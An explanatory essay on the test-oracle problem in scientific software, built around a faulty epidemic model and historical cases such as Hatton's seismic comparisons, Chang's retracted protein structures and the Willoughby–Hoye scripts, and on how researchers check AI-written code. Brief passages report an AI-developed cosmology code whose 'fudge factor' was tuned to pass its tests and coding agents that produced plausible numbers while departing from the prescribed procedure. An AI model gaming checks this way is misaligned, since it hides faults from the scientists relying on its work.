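# The test-oracle problem in scientific software written by AI

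## What is a test oracle, and why do scientific programs often lack one?

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output for a given input is correct. For a program that sorts names alphabetically, the oracle can be anyone who knows the alphabet. For a program that calculates income tax, it may be a set of cases that an accountant has worked out by hand. The tester runs the program and compares its output with the oracle's answer. Without an oracle, the tester can tell that the program runs but not whether its output is correct.

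The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a program when no oracle exists or using one is impractical. Software engineers have long studied the problem, which is especially severe in science because people write programs to simulate climates, molecules and weapons when they lack the answer and often have no other way to get it. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of research on how scientists test their programs, mentions nuclear weapons simulations, which scientists use to compute the effect of a modification because they cannot field-test the weapon. For decades scientists got by with partial substitutes for an oracle, helped by their familiarity with programs they had written themselves, which they lack when an AI system writes the program.

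### An epidemic program with a fault in it

A textbook model of an epidemic is enough to show the difficulty. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered, and it has an equation for how fast each number changes:

dS/dt = −bSI/N

dI/dt = bSI/N − gI

dR/dt = gI

Here b is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on and g the rate at which they recover, both per day. With g = 0.1, an infection lasts ten days on average. With b = 0.3, at the start, when nearly everyone else is susceptible, an infected person infects 0.3 others a day, so three in all. If the epidemic starts with a few cases and runs its course, about 94% of the population will have caught the disease.

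Now suppose the program uses 0.9b instead of b, perhaps because somebody tried a lower contact rate and forgot to remove the factor. The program then gives about 92%. The curve of infections still rises and falls as it should, and S, I and R still add up to N. A fault like this, which lets the program run to the end and give a plausible but wrong result, is a silent error. Someone who sees only the 92% has no reason to doubt it, and without an oracle they could not tell which figure is right even if they saw both.

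For this particular model there is an oracle, which is why it makes a good example. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −(b/g)S/N, and integrating that up to the point where nobody is infected any more gives a condition on z, the share of the population that ever catches the disease:

z = 1 − e^(−(b/g)z)

The solution is 0.94 when b/g = 3 and 0.92 when b/g = 2.7, so checking the program takes a few minutes with a calculator. But epidemiologists who advise governments want to include age groups, schools, travel and fading immunity. The stray 0.9 is just as easy to leave in that larger program, and there is generally no such formula to check the results against.

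Scientists have met the same situation with real software. Kanewala and Bieman cite work by Hatton and colleagues on several systems written for geoscientists. The systems all produced reasonable results, but the results were essentially different.

### Weyuker's "non-testable" programs

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces this use of the word "oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) challenged the common assumption that testers have an oracle. It calls a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if one could exist in theory but finding the correct output is too hard in practice. A tester can still run such a program on as many inputs as time allows, but has no way to judge the results.

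Weyuker gave several reasons why a program may lack an oracle. The most important for science is that people write some programs to find an answer nobody has yet. She pointed out that if they already knew the answer, they wouldn't need the program. Another reason is the volume of output. An epidemic program that prints a daily case count for each of 400 districts over a year produces 146,000 numbers, and nobody will check them all, even if each one can be checked.

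She also included programs that the tester misunderstands. This is an odd case, because the tester does have something that feels like an oracle. Epidemiologists speak of a "herd immunity threshold", which for b/g = 3 is two thirds of the population. A tester who takes this to mean that the epidemic stops at two thirds will reject the correct answer of 94% and go looking for a bug. (New infections begin to outnumber recoveries no longer once two thirds have had the disease, but the people infected at that moment go on infecting others.)

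The hardest of these reasons to overcome is that nobody knows the correct answer. More people can check more output, and a colleague can correct a tester's misunderstanding, but neither helps when the answer is unknown. Weyuker therefore proposed alternatives, including the pseudo-oracle, a separately written program for the same task.

### Where a verdict can come from

Barr and colleagues gathered 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on test oracles and related topics. They formally define an oracle as a *partial* function that takes a record of what the tester did to the program and what came out. It returns true or false, but may return nothing for some records. An oracle can therefore cover only some inputs, and scientists rarely have one that covers more.

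They compare oracles with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody can know except in trivial cases. An oracle is *sound* if every output it passes is correct, and *complete* if it passes every correct output. In general, an oracle cannot be both. They then sort oracles by where the verdict comes from, and we can try each kind on the epidemic program with its stray 0.9.

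A *specified* oracle comes from a formal specification, a statement in mathematical or logical notation of what the program must do. This is the largest group, with 317 publications. The three equations above are in a sense such a specification, but they describe smooth curves, and the program prints numbers at intervals that only approximate those curves. Somebody still has to decide how close the numbers must be. Barr and colleagues describe this as a general problem, because specifications tend to be abstract and matching them to a program's concrete output takes additional work.

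When there is no specification, the tester can try to *derive* an oracle from another source (245 publications). This could be the documentation, an earlier version of the program, a pseudo-oracle, or a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the output must change when the input changes in a known way. If last week's version printed 94% and this week's prints 92%, the tester has found a discrepancy but still doesn't know which version is wrong.

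An *implicit* oracle (76 publications) relies on general knowledge about software, for instance that a crash or a memory leak is nearly always a fault. It needs no knowledge of epidemics, but without that knowledge it cannot detect a silent error, so a program with such an error passes.

The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle is available and a person has to judge the output, and they are largely about reducing that work. An epidemiologist would reject a result of 5% or 140% but accept 92%. Kanewala and Bieman list this as a known weakness of expert judgement in scientific testing. They note that experts are unlikely to notice faults that change the output only slightly, and may not be objective about their own programs.

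*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single ground-truth oracle for a software system, because software engineering is partly a social process and one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. On this view, a tester needs only an agreed answer to whether a given test should pass or fail on a given version of the program. This seems right for a shopping website, but it fits the epidemic program poorly. Once the equations and the values of b and g are fixed, the answer is 94% whatever anyone agrees on, though people can reasonably disagree about whether those are the right equations.

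### What is different about scientific software

Kanewala and Bieman's review is old but still the best evidence on the oracle problem in scientific software. They searched the literature in January 2013, found more than 6,000 results, and kept the 62 studies that met their criteria. The review therefore describes scientists and software engineers who wrote their own programs, well before AI systems could write such programs for them.

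In 30% of the 62 studies, the researchers reported oracle problems as a challenge for testing. The causes overlap with Weyuker's. Scientists write programs to find unknown answers, so at best they have approximate solutions to compare with. The calculations or outputs may be too complex for anyone to predict the correct result. Some models are so uncertain that a given input has no single correct output, and the expected behaviour may then depend on an expert's opinion. Because scientists explore as they go, they often cannot specify at the start what the program should do, so they cannot derive an oracle from the requirements.

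The remaining cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can disagree in the last few digits. Testers therefore have to accept some difference between two outputs, called the tolerance, and Kanewala and Bieman found that choosing it is itself a problem.

For example, suppose a tester of the epidemic program has the correct results and accepts any output within 5% of them. The faulty program passes if the tester checks the final share, which is less than 3% off. It fails if the tester checks the peak, the largest share of the population infected at one time, which is about 26% instead of the correct 30%, a relative difference of about 13%. A tolerance of 1% would expose the fault in both places, but it might also reject a correct program that takes slightly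 longer time steps. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a tolerance that is too loose makes the oracle unsound, and one that is too tight makes it incomplete.

Kanewala and Bieman cite an experiment in which Kelly and colleagues found that reducing the tolerance increased the number of faults that testing exposed. They also cite Clune and colleagues, who broke an algorithm into small steps and tested each separately, so that rounding errors had less chance to accumulate. Testers who expect small discrepancies from rounding can also easily explain away one that comes from a real fault. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI-written programs for finite element analysis (a way of computing, for example, the stresses in a structure by dividing it into small pieces), likewise calls for a check from outside the process that wrote the code, with independently justified expected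 results and meaningful tolerances.

Kanewala and Bieman report that scientists tend to see the code and the model it implements as inseparable. Scientists run the code to assess the model, and do not necessarily look for faults in the code itself. To an epidemiologist, the program is the model, written in a form that a machine can execute, so nobody asks whether the program matches the model the epidemiologist has in mind. Kanewala and Bieman mention scientists who believed they had to modify their physics or develop new algorithms, and later discovered that the real problem was small faults in the code.

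### Wrong theory, wrong method, wrong code

A scientist starts with a theory and puts it into equations. Because a computer cannot follow smooth change exactly, the scientist then "discretises" the equations, replacing smooth change with a series of steps, and chooses an algorithm for taking them. Finally, someone writes the code. Kanewala and Bieman note that faults can enter at each of these stages, and the epidemic model can illustrate them all.

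The theory may be wrong. The equations assume that everyone mixes with everyone else and that recovery brings lasting immunity. If immunity to the real disease fades within months, the 94% figure is wrong even if the program computes it correctly.

The numerical method may be wrong even if every line of the program does what the programmer intended. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such equations, repeatedly multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the time step and adds the result to the current value. This gives 94% with hourly steps but about 99% with weekly steps, because the program calculates a whole week's infections from the rate at the start of the week, when more people were still susceptible.

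Or the code may be wrong, as with the stray 0.9, where theory and method are both fine and the program computes something else.

The usual terms for checking these things are *validation* and *verification*. As Kanewala and Bieman use them, validation means checking that the model correctly represents the phenomenon of interest, which concerns the theory. Verification means checking that the computational model works correctly, which concerns the method and the code. Their review also found that the definitions vary across the computational sciences. A test oracle, in the sense used here, belongs to verification. Testers use it to determine whether the program has computed what it was meant to compute, which can be true even if the theory is false.

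Kanewala and Bieman found that scientists usually validate their models and verify them mainly by mathematical analysis. They rarely test the code systematically for faults. Validation can miss these faults, because the output of faulty code may still match real data. Suppose an epidemiologist uses the faulty epidemic program to find the value of b that best fits a record of real cases. If the true value is 0.3, the program will return 0.333, since 0.9 times 0.333 is 0.3. The curves will fit the data, and the epidemiologist will publish a transmission rate that is 11% too high.

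A mismatch with the data is no easier to interpret, because it could come from the theory, the method or the code. Something similar to the epidemic example has already happened in AI-written scientific software. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of cosmology software that an AI system developed under a physicist's supervision, describes a "fudge factor" that passed every comparison with errors below 1%, although the underlying model was wrong. The factor had been tuned to the same conditions the tests used.

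### When an AI system wrote the program

Until now, whoever wrote the program has been able to draw on their memory of writing it, which is useful even though it is not an oracle. An epidemiologist who typed in the equations can go back to the line in question, see the 0.9 and remember how it got there.

Coding agents weaken that advantage. These AI systems write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026) writes that scientists used to be able to rely on their own coding skill to trust that an experiment had worked, but that an agent can now produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes, and convincing a human that they are accurate can take days or weeks. Barnes, an astronomer who has built a tool for supervising such agents, bases these times on experience and does not measure them. Still,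 it is hard to dispute that the slow part of the work is moving from writing code to verifying it.

Little of that verification seems to involve an oracle. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a survey in July and August 2025. The researchers surveyed, most of them at American universities, each described one task they had used an AI tool for and how they had judged the result. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher reported running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to how they had checked.

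These figures come from respondents' recollections of single episodes, involving a mix of tools that newer ones have since overtaken. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because O'Brien and colleagues counted a check only if the respondent explicitly mentioned it. But running the code is by far the most common check, and running the faulty epidemic program gives 92%. An agent's mistakes may not be obvious either. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (2026) cites tests called AutoMat, in which coding agents reproduced plausible numbers while departing from the prescribed scientific procedure.

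Software engineers have also begun to use AI to supply the oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies of oracles generated by large language models, the kind of AI system that also underlies coding agents. Whether such an oracle helps depends on what its criteria for a correct result are based on.

Suppose a coding agent has written an epidemic program with age groups, schools and travel. The program is tens of thousands of lines long, and the epidemiologist who wants to publish its results cannot fully read it. No formula gives the right answer. The program runs without reporting an error and prints 92%. What, if anything, would justify the epidemiologist in believing that result?

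## How were such programs checked before AI wrote them?

Scientists without an oracle have usually combined several weaker checks. They run the program on simplified cases, compare its output with earlier versions, other programs and measurements, and ask whether the result looks right to someone who knows the field. One check often catches a fault that another misses, but some faults have escaped them all and remained undetected in published work for years.

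### Five partial checks

The easiest check is usually a simplified case with a known answer. An epidemiologist whose program models age groups, schools and travel can run it with one age group and no schools or travel, and see whether it gives 94%. That would expose the stray 0.9 if the simplified run still uses the faulty line.

The test would not expose a fault in the parts of the program that the epidemiologist switched off. Programs with age groups use a table of contact rates, with a row for each group that catches the disease and a column for each group that passes it on. If the programmer swaps the rows and columns, children infect adults at the rate at which adults should infect children. With only one age group, the table has a single entry, so the swap changes nothing and the program still gives the correct 94%. A badly chosen case can also miss a fault in the part it does run.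 For example, setting b to zero would not reveal that the program multiplies b by 0.9, because the product is still zero and nobody catches the disease, as expected.

Comparing a program's output with that of an earlier version detects changes. NASA (2021) gives new users of its Ames Mars climate model a test of this kind. They simulate 20 Martian days, print the values for one time at a point just above the ground at the equator, and compare them with stored results. Differences in the fourth or fifth decimal place are acceptable, because computers and compilers (which translate code into machine instructions) vary. A match shows that the user has installed the model properly, which is all NASA claims for it. A faithful copy also reproduces any fault in the original. When a program is still under development, every improvement changes the output, so somebody has to decide whether a difference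 comes from the improvement or from a new mistake.

Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle in 1981, a second program whose answers are compared with the original's. Ideally, the programmer who writes it has not seen the original. It can be slow and simple because it is used only for this comparison. If the two programs give different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because both programmers may have misread the same ambiguous sentence or copied the same wrong formula from a textbook. A mistake that a program and its check have in common is a shared error, and the check cannot reveal it. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs.

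Sometimes the second program is more detailed than the first. Savijarvi, Crisp and Harri (2002), in *Intercomparison of radiation codes for Mars Models*, compared the radiation calculations for Mars models with a program that works from first principles and treats each line of the spectrum separately. Their reference case was a carbon dioxide atmosphere with optional trace gases and five different amounts of dust. This comparison can expose faults in how a model handles dust, but not in how it handles ice clouds.

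A match with measurements can hide a fault, as it did when the epidemiologist fitted the faulty program to real cases. Some programs also have no suitable measurements to check them against. Seismic software, for example, works out underground rock layers from echoes, but drilling a well to check the result disturbs the rock, as Hatton points out in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*.

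The remaining check is the judgement of someone who knows the field, which Barr and colleagues treat as the last resort. Experts do catch faults this way. The developers of the Mars Climate Database, a collection of simulated Martian weather, keep a public list of its problems. In an entry in *MCDv6.1 fixes and improvements towards an MCDv6.2*, emillour relays a remark by a user, Ralf Lorenz, that one of the heat flows at the surface was zero at every point on his plot, which "doesn't seem right". The same entry mentions negative values for the sunlight reflected to space. Anyone who knows how atmospheres work can see that such numbers need explaining, but an expert could not see this from the epidemic program's 92%.

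### Nine programs for the same echoes

By the early 1990s, the oil industry had unintentionally built a large collection of pseudo-oracles. Companies that search for oil and gas send sound into the ground, record the echoes, and use software to turn the recordings into a picture of the rock. Because the companies compete, they wrote their software separately and kept it confidential. About 15 large packages existed, all written in Fortran and based on the same or similar published mathematics. *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994) compared the results of nine of these packages when they processed the same data with the same settings.

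Hatton (1997) describes the design in *The T-Experiments*. The main test had 14 processing steps, all with published algorithms, and the output of each step was the input of the next. The experimenters compared the packages after every step. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every setting a user could choose, and the experimenters checked that the companies had followed it. A typical package had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment used perhaps 150,000. All the companies had a quality system and a written testing policy, and Hatton calls some of these exceptionally thorough.

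The experimenters scaled all the outputs to the same maximum and calculated how far the packages lay from their common average. On this measure, a difference of around 5% is visible to the naked eye when the data are plotted. Hatton gives the following spreads:

| Point in the processing | Spread between packages |
|---|---|
| After reading the data from tape | 0.001% |
| After the fourth comparison point | about 8% |
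| Sixth to tenth points, which involve heavy computation | about 30–100%, with a few larger values |
| After a step that compresses the data | about 20% |
| Where a geoscientist inspects the result | about 100% |

The average difference grew more slowly than these spreads, by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code according to Hatton and Roberts. A single step takes roughly 5,000 lines to implement, so each step added a little over 1% on average. The rate describes how disagreement builds up as data pass through more code. It does not come from comparing long programs with short ones, and there is no particular reason to expect the same rate in another field.

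The packages agreed to six significant figures at the start but only one or two by the end, and geologists needed two or three for some of their conclusions. Experienced geoscientists from companies outside the study looked at the nine final pictures and confirmed that the differences could change conclusions about where the oil or gas was. In Hatton's summary, somebody could drill a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

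Hatton and Roberts attribute the disagreement to software faults, and they have good evidence for at least part of it. Many outputs were shifted by one or two time steps, as happens when a programmer starts counting from one instead of zero. Hatton and Roberts removed these shifts before calculating the differences, so the figures above would otherwise be worse. Differences between computers cannot explain much, because a single package run on different machines with different compilers still agreed to four significant figures. They also reported several discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault each time, and correcting it made the discrepancy disappear.

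Still, the "several" discrepancies that were traced don't account for all of the disagreement. Two competent programmers can implement the same published formula differently, for instance at the edges of the data, without either making a mistake. In the experiment's 20 side branches, which used proprietary algorithms with looser specifications, the packages disagreed two to seven times as much as in the main sequence. So interpretation clearly matters when the specification is loose, and it may have contributed to the disagreement in the main sequence too. The cause makes little difference to a geologist choosing where to drill, since the nine pictures disagree either way.

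The developers had tested these packages and experts had used them for years, but some of the faults had gone unnoticed. Comparing a package with its earlier version wouldn't have helped much, because even a single package under normal development agreed with its own earlier output to only one or two figures. The companies also couldn't have picked the most reliable package as the oracle. One package did poorly throughout, but which of the others was furthest from the rest varied.

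The differences also tended to follow the patterns in the data rather than being random, so a geologist could easily mistake them for geological features. Correcting faults brought the packages' results closer together, but as Hatton later observed, nobody could say what they were converging to.

### Three errors that got through

Kanewala and Bieman note that scientists have had to retract published work because of software faults. The best-known case is probably that of Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute, whose group studied proteins that carry substances across bacterial membranes. The group used X-ray crystallography, which reconstructs a molecule's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. Many of the scattered beams come in pairs of almost equal intensity, and the sign of the small difference distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image.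 The group's in-house data-processing program swapped the two members of each pair, which reversed the sign, so the group fitted its models to a mirror image of the real protein.

The first of these structures appeared in 2001, and Chang and his colleagues retracted five papers in December 2006. Their data were too coarse to show that the protein's spirals turned the wrong way, which would normally reveal a mirror-image structure. In their retraction, they also explained that their method for refining the models had produced reasonable statistics even for wrong structures. They had later published structures of the same protein from other bacteria, which seemed to support the first one but shared its error, because the group had put all the data through the same program.

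Experts were not much help here. Greg Miller reported in *Science* at the time that one group of biochemists had found it hard to get journals to accept results that contradicted Chang's structure. The reviewers had a published structure to compare these results with, but that structure was wrong. A separate measurement finally exposed the error. In 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published the structure of a related protein from another bacterium, and it looked quite different. Chang's group then went back to its own processing and found the swapped pairs.

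The "Willoughby–Hoye" scripts are short Python programs that chemists use to identify molecules. Patrick Willoughby, Thomas Hoye and a colleague published them in 2014 as part of a guide to calculating NMR chemical shifts, which depend on how a molecule's atoms are arranged. A chemist calculates the shifts for each candidate structure and sees which set best matches the measured shifts. A flexible molecule takes on several shapes, so the scripts average the shifts over those shapes, giving more weight to lower-energy shapes.

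To do this, they have to match the file containing each shape's energy with the file containing its shifts. The scripts relied on the files arriving in a consistent order, but the Python function that listed them used whatever order the operating system returned. The files came in the right order on some systems, but on others the scripts could attach one shape's energy to another shape's shifts. Suppose a molecule spends 80% of its time in a shape with a shift of 172 and 20% in one with a shift of 175. The correct average is 172.6, but exchanging the weights gives 174.4, which is also an ordinary value for a carbon atom.

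The fault remained for five years, until researchers at the University of Hawaii who were studying compounds from a cyanobacterium in 2019 got different results from the same scripts and data on different computers. In their example the results differed by less than 1%, which a chemist might easily have attributed to rounding. News reports said that the fault might affect more than 100 published studies, but that figure is not a count of studies that reached a wrong conclusion. A chemist who always used the same computer would have got the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the calculation would have given false reassurance.

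It helped that the scripts were public. It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021) notes that publishing software does not guarantee correct results, but withholding it makes such checks impossible. But even public code is hard to rerun under its original conditions. Chemistry World quotes Konrad Hinsen, who develops molecular dynamics software in France, on an old Python script of his that depends on 200 other packages, all of which have since changed.

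The error in NASA's Ames Mars model is less famous and in some ways more worrying, because correcting it initially made the model look worse. The team discovered the error themselves after publishing a 2019 paper documenting the model. *Correcting a Radiation Code Error in the NASA/Ames Legacy Mars Global Climate Model*, a conference presentation from December 2021, reported that the error had made water-ice clouds only about half as opaque to infrared radiation as they should have been. When the team corrected it, the simulated planet became too wet and too cloudy. The work was published in 2023.

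The team then changed one other number, the "contact parameter", which controls how easily ice particles begin to form, from 0.975 to 0.965. This brought back much of the earlier behaviour, including the seasonal cycle of water vapour and the effect on temperature of the cloud belt that forms when Mars is farthest from the Sun. But the clouds in that belt were only about half as thick as before.

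This suggests why the original output had looked acceptable. In that belt, the faulty model had about twice as much cloud, but a given amount of cloud had about half the infrared effect, so the two differences roughly cancelled and the temperatures came out about right. The same thing happens to the epidemiologist who fits b to real cases, except that nobody needs to have adjusted the contact parameter to hide anything. A change of about 1% in a number that nobody knows exactly was enough. Both versions would have passed a check of temperatures alone, and someone who judged the correction by its first results would have undone it.

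### What AI-written code should be compared with

The nine seismic packages were probably better than most scientific software of their time, since Hatton and Roberts say that the industry's quality standards were above average. In a companion survey of 55 Fortran packages from many fields, Hatton analysed the code without running it and found about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines. These faults were misuses of the programming language that were likely to cause trouble in some circumstances, so not all would have changed a result. But the packages were in regular use, and their developers considered them fully tested.

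Hatton estimates that released software contains between 1 and 10 defects per 1,000 lines, with perhaps 0.1 for some very good systems. At 1 to 10 per 1,000, a 20,000-line epidemic program written by competent people would contain 20 to 200 defects. Many of them might never matter. Hatton cites a study of IBM products by Adams, in which about a third of the faults took more than 5,000 years of running time to cause their first failure. Users are unlikely to encounter such faults, but testing is also unlikely to find them.

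Scientists need to know how often a defect makes a published result wrong, but the evidence is poor. Hatton notes that most research has counted defects, because measuring their effect on the output is much harder. Soergel (2014), in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*, argued that wrong results of this kind could be widespread. After reviewers objected, he softened his language and accepted that he had no empirical evidence of how often software errors invalidate results. The three cases above can't be used to estimate that rate either, since they are known only because somebody happened to expose them.

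The rate at which scientific software written by people gives wrong results is unknown, so nobody can say whether AI-written software does so more or less often. Assuming that the rate for the older software was close to zero would be a mistake. A fairer standard is the one Hatton proposed for programs written by people. He thought scientists should treat a computed result with "the same measure of disbelief as an unconfirmed physical experiment" and try to confirm it with at least one independent program.

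When a result did look wrong, though, someone could read the code and find the cause. The seismic developers found a particular fault behind every discrepancy they investigated, Chang's group found the reversed sign, and the chemists in Hawaii found the assumption about file order.

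## What is lost when the scientist cannot read the code?

Most of the checks in the previous section use a program's output, so they are only as good as the scientist's idea of what that output should be. A scientist who can read the code can compare each line with the equation it should implement, without knowing whether 92% or 94% of the population will catch the disease. Reading is therefore especially valuable when a program has no oracle.

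### Checking the infection term

In the simple epidemic model, bSI/N people become infected per day. The faulty program might calculate this as follows:

`new_infections = 0.9 * b * S * I / N`

A reader who compares this line with the equation will find b, S, I and N where they belong, but also a 0.9 that does not appear in the equation. They can see that the 0.9 needs explaining even if they don't know the correct final share.

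This still works when the model is too complicated for a formula to give that share. Suppose the population consists of children (group 1) and adults (group 2). The number of children who become infected per day is then

S₁(b₁₁I₁/N₁ + b₁₂I₂/N₂)

where b₁₂ is the rate at which children catch the disease from adults. A programmer who swaps the rows and columns of the contact table puts b₂₁ where b₁₂ should be. The simplified test with one age group could not reveal this swap, but a reader can see it from the order of the subscripts.

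But reading the code cannot show that the equations are wrong for the disease, and it is poor at revealing faults that no single line contains. Weekly time steps, for example, give a wrong answer even if every line is correct. The Willoughby–Hoye scripts were short and public, but the line that listed the files looked fine to anyone who didn't know that the order of the files could vary.

### How many faults do readers find?

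In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985; journal version 1987) asked 74 people to find the faults in small programs. The four programs had no comments and contained 34 faults in total. Of the participants, 42 were advanced students and 32 were professionals who wrote ground software for satellites. The professionals had backgrounds in mathematics, physics and engineering, so they were somewhat like the scientists discussed here.

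Each participant used three techniques, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs based on the specification, ran the program and looked for wrong output. In structural testing, they chose inputs to make the program execute every statement.

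The professionals did best by reading the code, even though they had mainly used functional testing before. They found 16 percentage points more of each program's faults than with the two kinds of testing (95% confidence interval about 10 to 22 points), and about 1.5 more faults per hour. The students found no more faults by reading than by functional testing. When other researchers repeated the experiment in the 1990s with 50 students and small C programs, the three techniques were about equally effective and functional testing was the most efficient.

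Even the professionals must have missed a fair number of faults. Participants who tested a program noticed only 70.3% of the faults visible in their own test output, so they found at most about 70% of all the faults. Adding 16 points gives a ceiling of about 86% for the share the professionals found by reading. This ceiling is rough, since the 70.3% includes the students, and the true share is probably well below it, because some faults never affected the test output.

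Unlike many scientists, the testers had a specification that described correct output. So the experiment probably understates how much reading the code helps when there is no oracle. But Basili and Selby used small programs, and their results may not carry over to a program of 20,000 lines.

Basili and Selby also found that reading was better than either kind of testing at finding "interface" faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. The swapped contact table could easily be a fault of this kind, if one part of the program writes the table and another reads it. They also asked the professionals to estimate what share of the faults they had found. The readers' estimates correlated fairly well with the actual share (0.79), but those of the functional testers, who only ran the program, had no relation to it.

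There is less evidence on reading AI-written code. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, interviewed 14 researchers at the University of Michigan after a May 2024 survey there, and ten of them supplied logs of their chats with AI tools. One researcher had asked ChatGPT for a program that processed a signal by the steps listed in a published paper, and received about 40 lines. The program smoothed the signal over a window twice as long as it should have been, and a block with the comment "merge close bursts" didn't merge anything. The researcher listed line-by-line reading among their usual checks and could compare the code with the paper's description, but noticed nothing unusual until the interviewer asked. We can't tell how closely they had read these lines.

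O'Brien also cites a study by Kabir and colleagues, in which programmers reviewed ChatGPT's answers to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. About half the answers contained incorrect information, and programmers with moderate experience missed the errors in 39% of answers.

### Why the code goes unread

Scientists leave AI-written code unread for several reasons, which are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

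Often there is too much code to read. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight case studies of coding agents, including a rewrite of a genomics program with more than 20,000 lines. If a careful reader gets through 200 lines an hour, 20,000 lines take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The scientist can ask for less code at a time. Another option is to read only the parts that contain the science, which might be a few hundred lines in the epidemic program, but the scientist would then miss a fault elsewhere, such as in the code that loads the contact table.

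Or the scientist may not know the programming language. In Python, 365/7 gives 52.14. In Rust, dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder, so the same expression gives 52. An epidemiologist who knows only Python could read a Rust program that converts yearly rates to weekly ones and approve this slightly wrong division. This problem is common because scientists use AI tools largely for languages they don't know well. O'Brien found that 53% of the 199 researchers in the 2024 survey used more than one main language. Those interviewed often used ChatGPT because they had joined a laboratory that worked in an unfamiliar language or had inherited code written in one.

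Philip Ewels, of the company Seqera, built RustQC with coding agents although he was inexperienced in Rust. The program does the work of 15 older tools that check the quality of RNA-sequencing data. Ewels relied on comparing its output with theirs instead of reviewing the code line by line, and he and his co-contributors report that the numbers were equivalent. Li and colleagues, whose report has lead authors at OpenAI, did not independently reproduce all the contributors' results. Ewels could work this way because the older tools existed, but our epidemiologist has nothing to compare the new program with. Reading can also help when other checks are available. For svb, a data-compression library from the same report, reading the code caught what the tests had missed.

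The scientist may also be unfamiliar with the science behind the code. In the written accounts that O'Brien and colleagues analysed, one researcher described using AI to write a function with "heavy math that I didn't fully understand, and didn't need to fully understand", then confirming that it returned the expected results on test cases. Another asked which methods could find clusters in some data, and the tool recommended both a method and a way to choose the number of clusters. Someone in this position may be able to read every line and still not know whether the code does the right thing. A colleague from the relevant field might help them judge that, but a programming course won't.

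Finally, some scientists could read the code but don't take the time. One respondent admitted to reading less as the code grew longer and more complicated, and increasingly "just running the code and seeing what happens". Another usually reviewed code only after seeing that it worked. A supervisor or a journal could address this by requiring a review, but that would not help much if nobody in the group knew Rust.

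### An author who can say why

Suppose the epidemiologist does read the program and finds the 0.9. It could be left over from an experiment with a lower contact rate, or it could be deliberate, perhaps because someone assumed that a tenth of infected people stay at home. The line looks the same in both cases, so reading it more carefully won't show which explanation is right. The epidemiologist needs to ask the person who wrote it or read that person's notes.

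Scientists can understand code by reading it or by asking its author, and they can lose either option without losing the other. A professor who can't read a student's R code can still ask the student about it, while a researcher who inherits a script from a former colleague may be able to read it but have nobody to ask. O'Brien describes a researcher who inherited a script of more than 1,000 lines for collecting data online and asked ChatGPT which of two attention checks to use. ChatGPT recommended one for its style and error handling. But one check included an instruction to turn up the volume and try again, while the other allowed up to two more attempts and had no instruction about volume. The person who wrote them would probably have known whether the volume mattered.

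When an agent writes a program in a language the scientist doesn't know, the scientist lacks both an understanding of the code and the reasons behind it from the start. A former colleague who wrote the code would at least have had reasons, and may have left traces of them in emails or a thesis. With an agent, a person may never have chosen a value such as 0.9. O'Brien and colleagues cite Storey's argument that code produced without the programmer's full understanding builds up a debt in comprehension and intent. The missing reason for the 0.9 is a debt in intent, and the scientist cannot recover that reason just by reading the code.

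A scientist who cannot read the code can ask the AI to explain it. Four of the 14 researchers in O'Brien's interviews said they used its explanations as a check. One accepted a function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". O'Brien considers this circular, because the explanation is itself unverified until someone compares it with outside documentation, and many of these researchers were using ChatGPT because they found the documentation too hard to use.

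An explanation of *what* a line does is still useful because somebody can check it. If the AI tells an epidemiologist that a line of Rust reduces new infections by 10%, a colleague who knows Rust can confirm it in a minute, and the epidemiologist can judge whether the model should include the reduction. AI can also help find errors. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey was reviewing a paper with about 2,000 lines of code and could see that something was wrong in the paper. The respondent described the problem to ChatGPT and reported that it found the exact error instantly.

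Explanations of *why* the line is there are much harder to check. A language model asked about the 0.9 in a new conversation has only the code to go on, like any other reader. It may well say that the factor accounts for people staying at home, which sounds sensible whether or not it is the reason the line was written. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a scientist can compare a human author's account with notebooks or colleagues' memories. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the record of the session in which it wrote the code. If the instructions in that record include the fact that a tenth of infected people stay at home, the epidemiologist has good evidence of where the 0.9 came from. The factor is suspect if the record contains nothing about this, even if the explanation sounds good.

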